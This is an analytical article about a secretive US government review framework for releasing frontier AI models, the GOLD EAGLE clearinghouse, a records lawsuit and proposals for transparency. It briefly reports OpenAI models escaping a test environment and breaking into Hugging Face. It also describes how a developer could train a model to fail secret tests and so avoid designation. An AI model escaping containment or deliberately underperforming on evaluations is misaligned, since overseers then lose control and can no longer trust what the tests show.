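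The clearinghouse launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. The White House said in a press release that the clearinghouse had already begun collecting and prioritising software flaws from across industry. The release did not identify the participating companies, the terms they had accepted or the programme's legal basis. Companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect them from lawsuits. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official admitted at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

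The framework was ready by the 1 August deadline. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly sent back edits, so three of the companies subject to the review helped write its rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. Officials went over the framework with industry staff on 4 August, while uninvited companies, researchers and US allies had to guess what it said.

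### Voluntary review and government-cleared customers

The government calls the framework voluntary, which implies that a developer can decline the review and release its model anyway. De Mooy agrees that a developer can legally do this, since an executive order can't create penalties or licences unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted.

In practice, developers have reasons to cooperate. Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks, with no published criteria for getting them back. Its rivals could see that refusing a request might lead to an order. De Mooy thinks laboratories probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. A company may also want the review so that it can tell customers its model passed.

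The evidence on who chooses the early customers is better. In October the government described 28 of its records as messages to AI laboratories "identifying trusted partners cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", in the words of Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government said it derived the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. If that description is accurate, the companies supplied the names, and officials told them which customers could have the model early.

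The number of names that officials removed would show whether the companies or the government chose who got access. Suppose the companies submitted 150 customers. If officials cleared 148, the companies would in effect be choosing, with the government correcting an occasional mistake. If officials cleared only 20, the government would be deciding which businesses got a head start. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access, but she gave no figure for rejections, and neither has the government.

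Critics fear that officials will use this power to reward friends and punish opponents. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge found in August that the government had acted unlawfully against Anthropic, including when the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. These reports make it harder for the government to ask for trust without giving outsiders a way to check, though neither shows that politics affected the choice of trusted partners.

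### The records lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent expedited requests under the Freedom of Information Act to the cyber director's office, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the text of the framework, the companies involved, the terms of GOLD EAGLE and the legal authority for both. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

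Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" of the review. It said it did not want classified information, and it left the benchmarks and the thresholds for coverage out of its request. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the executive order classified only the benchmarking, so the rest of the framework should be open unless another exemption applies.

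The group asked for the records by 30 September because they would be almost no use later. Congress had to decide whether to renew the 2015 law, and every few weeks developers were putting new models through a review whose rules outsiders could not yet examine. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that the government had given to companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

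On 30 October the government answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. It claimed that it could not release any part of a record separately. Its letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the agency's legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, summarised the index as follows.

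| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the search may have missed them. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it reported on 6 November.

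### Do the exemptions fit the records?

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security. In its letter, the government warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage". But on 3 August an unnamed White House official, asked about the framework, told reporters that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the official was wrong or somebody classified the framework later. US rules allow an agency to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes charge of the decision for that document. The judge could ask which official took charge and when.

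The government also shared the framework with AI companies, but that doesn't prove it was unclassified, since company employees can hold security clearances. It is also unclear whether the 28 messages were classified. If they were ordinary emails that gave the names of trusted partners to people without clearances, officials were not treating those names as secrets that could gravely damage the country.

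Under Exemption 3, an agency can withhold what another law tells it to keep confidential. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects technical information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. But the framework went from the government to companies. Companies did supply the customer lists, but a list of customers isn't obviously information about a threat. The government could argue that naming the organisations with the best defensive tools reveals something about the defences, though that argument is weaker for a seven-page set of procedures.

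According to FOIA Advisor's summary of an export-control case, the court said agencies need not release any part of a record that they properly withhold under Exemption 3. If the judge here took the same view and accepted the government's reading of the 2015 law, Protect Democracy could not get even a heavily redacted framework.

Exemption 4 covers confidential business information from outside the government, and the government claims it only for the 28 messages. The exemption protects a company's customer list, for example, because a rival could use the list to poach clients. But the messages also contain the government's decision on each name, which the companies didn't supply. Officials could black out the names and release the rest, including any conditions they attached to access.

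Exemption 5 protects the government's internal advice so that officials can argue candidly before they decide. The draft order fits this exemption well because it dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version and reportedly includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The exemption is a poor fit for the framework, because the framework appears to be the finished decision and officials have already shown it to outsiders.

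The draft order is also the only record that the government cites on its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government could name any statute it relies on without helping an adversary or revealing its lawyers' discussion, which it is reasonable to protect. If no statute authorises the review, companies deciding whether to volunteer have an even stronger interest in knowing that.

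The government has to defend all these claims if the case continues. Under the standard summarised in an unrelated ruling published by U.S. Courts, the judge considers the agency's decision afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and puts the burden of justification on the agency. Even so, judges often defer to officials on national security, as the 2003 ruling on Patriot Act totals showed. The most useful step would be for the judge to read the seven pages in private and ask the government to justify each passage.

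### What the index gives away

The index is a small piece of aggregate reporting. Outsiders learned from it the framework's title, length and date, the number of messages about trusted partners, and the period those messages covered. American agencies can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, but here the government confirmed that all 30 records exist.

The first message to a laboratory about trusted partners went out 36 days before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing customers before they had finished writing the rules, and may have judged the first customers by a different standard. The messages continued until at least 17 September, two days after the parties narrowed the request, so the practice did not end with the June restrictions.

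A count of 28 messages doesn't establish how many partners or models were involved. One message might list 40 partners and another might add a single name, and several might concern the same model. The messages average fewer than two pages each, but nobody can estimate the number of partners from the page count without seeing the layout.

The index weakens the government's case for withholding simple totals. Anyone, including foreign intelligence services, can now see that the government sent 28 messages to AI laboratories about early access, and roughly when. Publishing the number of organisations in those messages would probably not be too dangerous.

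However, a records request is a poor way to get that number. The Freedom of Information Act gives people access to existing documents but doesn't require agencies to compile statistics. If no document states the total, a requester will at best get a redacted list and have to count the blacked-out entries. Regular figures therefore require a separate duty to report.

### Sorting the secrets

The government withholds whole records, and so treats everything in them as equally sensitive. But the five questions about what an adversary could learn have different answers for different facts.

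| Fact | Best reason for secrecy | Does it justify withholding? |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Developers or foreign states could prepare for the tests | Yes, apart from the broad dangers tested |
| Thresholds for coverage | Developers could aim just below them | Only for the exact benchmark scores |
| Partners' names | Thieves would know where to look, and rivals would see customer lists | Yes, before general release; less so afterwards |
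| Number of partners | None of the stated grounds fits | No |
| Length of reviews | Rivals could guess launch dates | Only until the model is public |
| Outcomes | Rivals could learn of unannounced models | Only until the company announces the model |

Secrecy about test methods is the easiest to defend, and Protect Democracy doesn't challenge it. If a developer knew the exact problems, it could train a model to fail them and so avoid designation. A foreign state could learn which attacks the NSA thinks a model can carry out. Secrecy about which broad dangers the government tests for is harder to defend. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident within about six weeks, and outside evaluators published their own. Protect Democracy points out that evaluators working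 on model escapes don't know whether the government tests for them. The government could tell them in one line, and this would not help a developer manipulate its results.

The order classifies the benchmarking process used to set the threshold, but it is unclear whether the threshold itself is also secret. De Mooy wants public thresholds like those in export rules, and thinks a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will review it.

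A threshold based on computing power, often set at 10²⁶ operations, is useful because a company can tell in advance whether a model will cross it. But a developer can stay just below the threshold, use a more efficient method, or add a dangerous skill later through cheap training. De Mooy therefore treats computing power as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

Trusted partners' names need more protection than other facts about them, because thieves could use the names to target the partners' staff. The risk falls once anyone can buy the model, but a list of names would still be of some use to thieves, since many of the same organisations will probably receive the next model early. After general release, the government could publish every partner's sector and country, and the names of those that agree.

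Excluded companies need to know the criteria for becoming a partner more than they need the partners' names. Protect Democracy says that independent and open-source developers have no visible way to become partners. Neither customer confidentiality nor the risk of theft justifies hiding the criteria.

The government has published a 30-day limit on its exclusive access. Publishing the actual times would show whether it keeps to that limit. The times could reveal a company's launch plans if officials released them during a review, but not once the model is on sale. Outcomes are often visible without an announcement, as when Fable 5 disappeared in June. But the public couldn't see whether officials had also asked a company to weaken a model or drop a group of customers before launch, so published outcomes need to include conditions as well as refusals.

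The Vulnerabilities Equities Process for software flaws has a public charter, although its subject is at least as sensitive as the AI framework's. Getting that charter published also took a lawsuit.

### De Mooy's proposal

De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with dangerous cyber skills before release, but she is concerned that a review without published rules gives officials unlimited discretion. She proposes rules for the decisions and for what the public learns.

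The review would have a maximum length, and the developer could release the model if time ran out. To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name their legal authority and state their reasons. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. The developer would receive written reasons and could appeal to a different government authority.

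If the framework really is voluntary, a developer could release its model on the day of the deadline even without a rule for automatic release. This answers the objection that an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. Officials who object to automatic release would be admitting that participation is less voluntary than they claim. They might still reasonably want one extension, with the reasons on record, for a model that raises a new kind of danger.

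De Mooy wants the public to get annual unclassified figures on the models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes. Congress would get an unclassified summary. She would let officials classify technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

Annual figures would be easy and safe to produce, but too slow on their own. If the government published its first figures in August 2027, they would cover models that companies had long since replaced. The counts would also be small. If officials reviewed eight models and restricted one that its developer had not announced, rivals might work out whose it was, and thieves might learn that the company had something worth stealing. The government could leave unannounced models out of the breakdown until the following year, while still counting them in the total. It should also report how many reviews exceeded 30 days.

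Her second proposal, prompt public notice of any restriction, would address the delay. On 12 June customers found out about the restriction when the models stopped working. A notice that day could have listed the models, the legal power used, a general reason and what Anthropic had to do to have the restriction lifted, without describing the flaw or attack that worried officials. For an unreleased model, the notice could wait until the developer announced the model.

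Her third proposal covers what happens if officials don't report. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of waivers and extensions, and the programme would eventually end unless lawmakers renewed it. This is the most important part, because voluntary publication can stop. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre used to publish its assessments of models, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it no longer does. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think the closer tie could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings.

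The suggested penalties would work unevenly. The NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department have inspectors general, but the White House, which includes the cyber director's office, does not. An expiry date would also have little effect because no law created the review, so Congress would first have to put it into law. That law should also say who must collect the figures, or the report may list them as "unknown", as the first report on software flaws did.

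### Congress and the power to withhold protection

Members of both parties have complained about the government's handling of AI, though for different reasons. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, published a letter about reports that officials had told the testing centre to stop publishing its findings. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who accused Trump of "completely failing to keep us safe from the dangers of AI". In the same article, the White House responded that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that some tests could involve classified information. That is a good reason to withhold the tests, but it doesn't justify withholding the rest of the framework.

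The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 was among the bills before Congress when De Mooy wrote in August. It would require transparency from developers, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The public would learn more about the companies, but not about how officials choose trusted partners unless the final law also required the government to report on its own decisions. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. This would help Congress respond to accidents, but not detect favouritism in a review where nothing had gone wrong.

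Congress has a quicker way to get answers, because the administration says GOLD EAGLE depends on the 2015 law's legal protections, which Congress would have to renew. In August the Senate voted to extend them to 11 December, while the House passed a funding bill without an extension. Lawmakers could make any longer renewal conditional on a yearly public report giving GOLD EAGLE's legal basis, its terms, the number of companies in it and the number of trusted partners. The administration would then have to choose between publishing this limited information and losing the protections.
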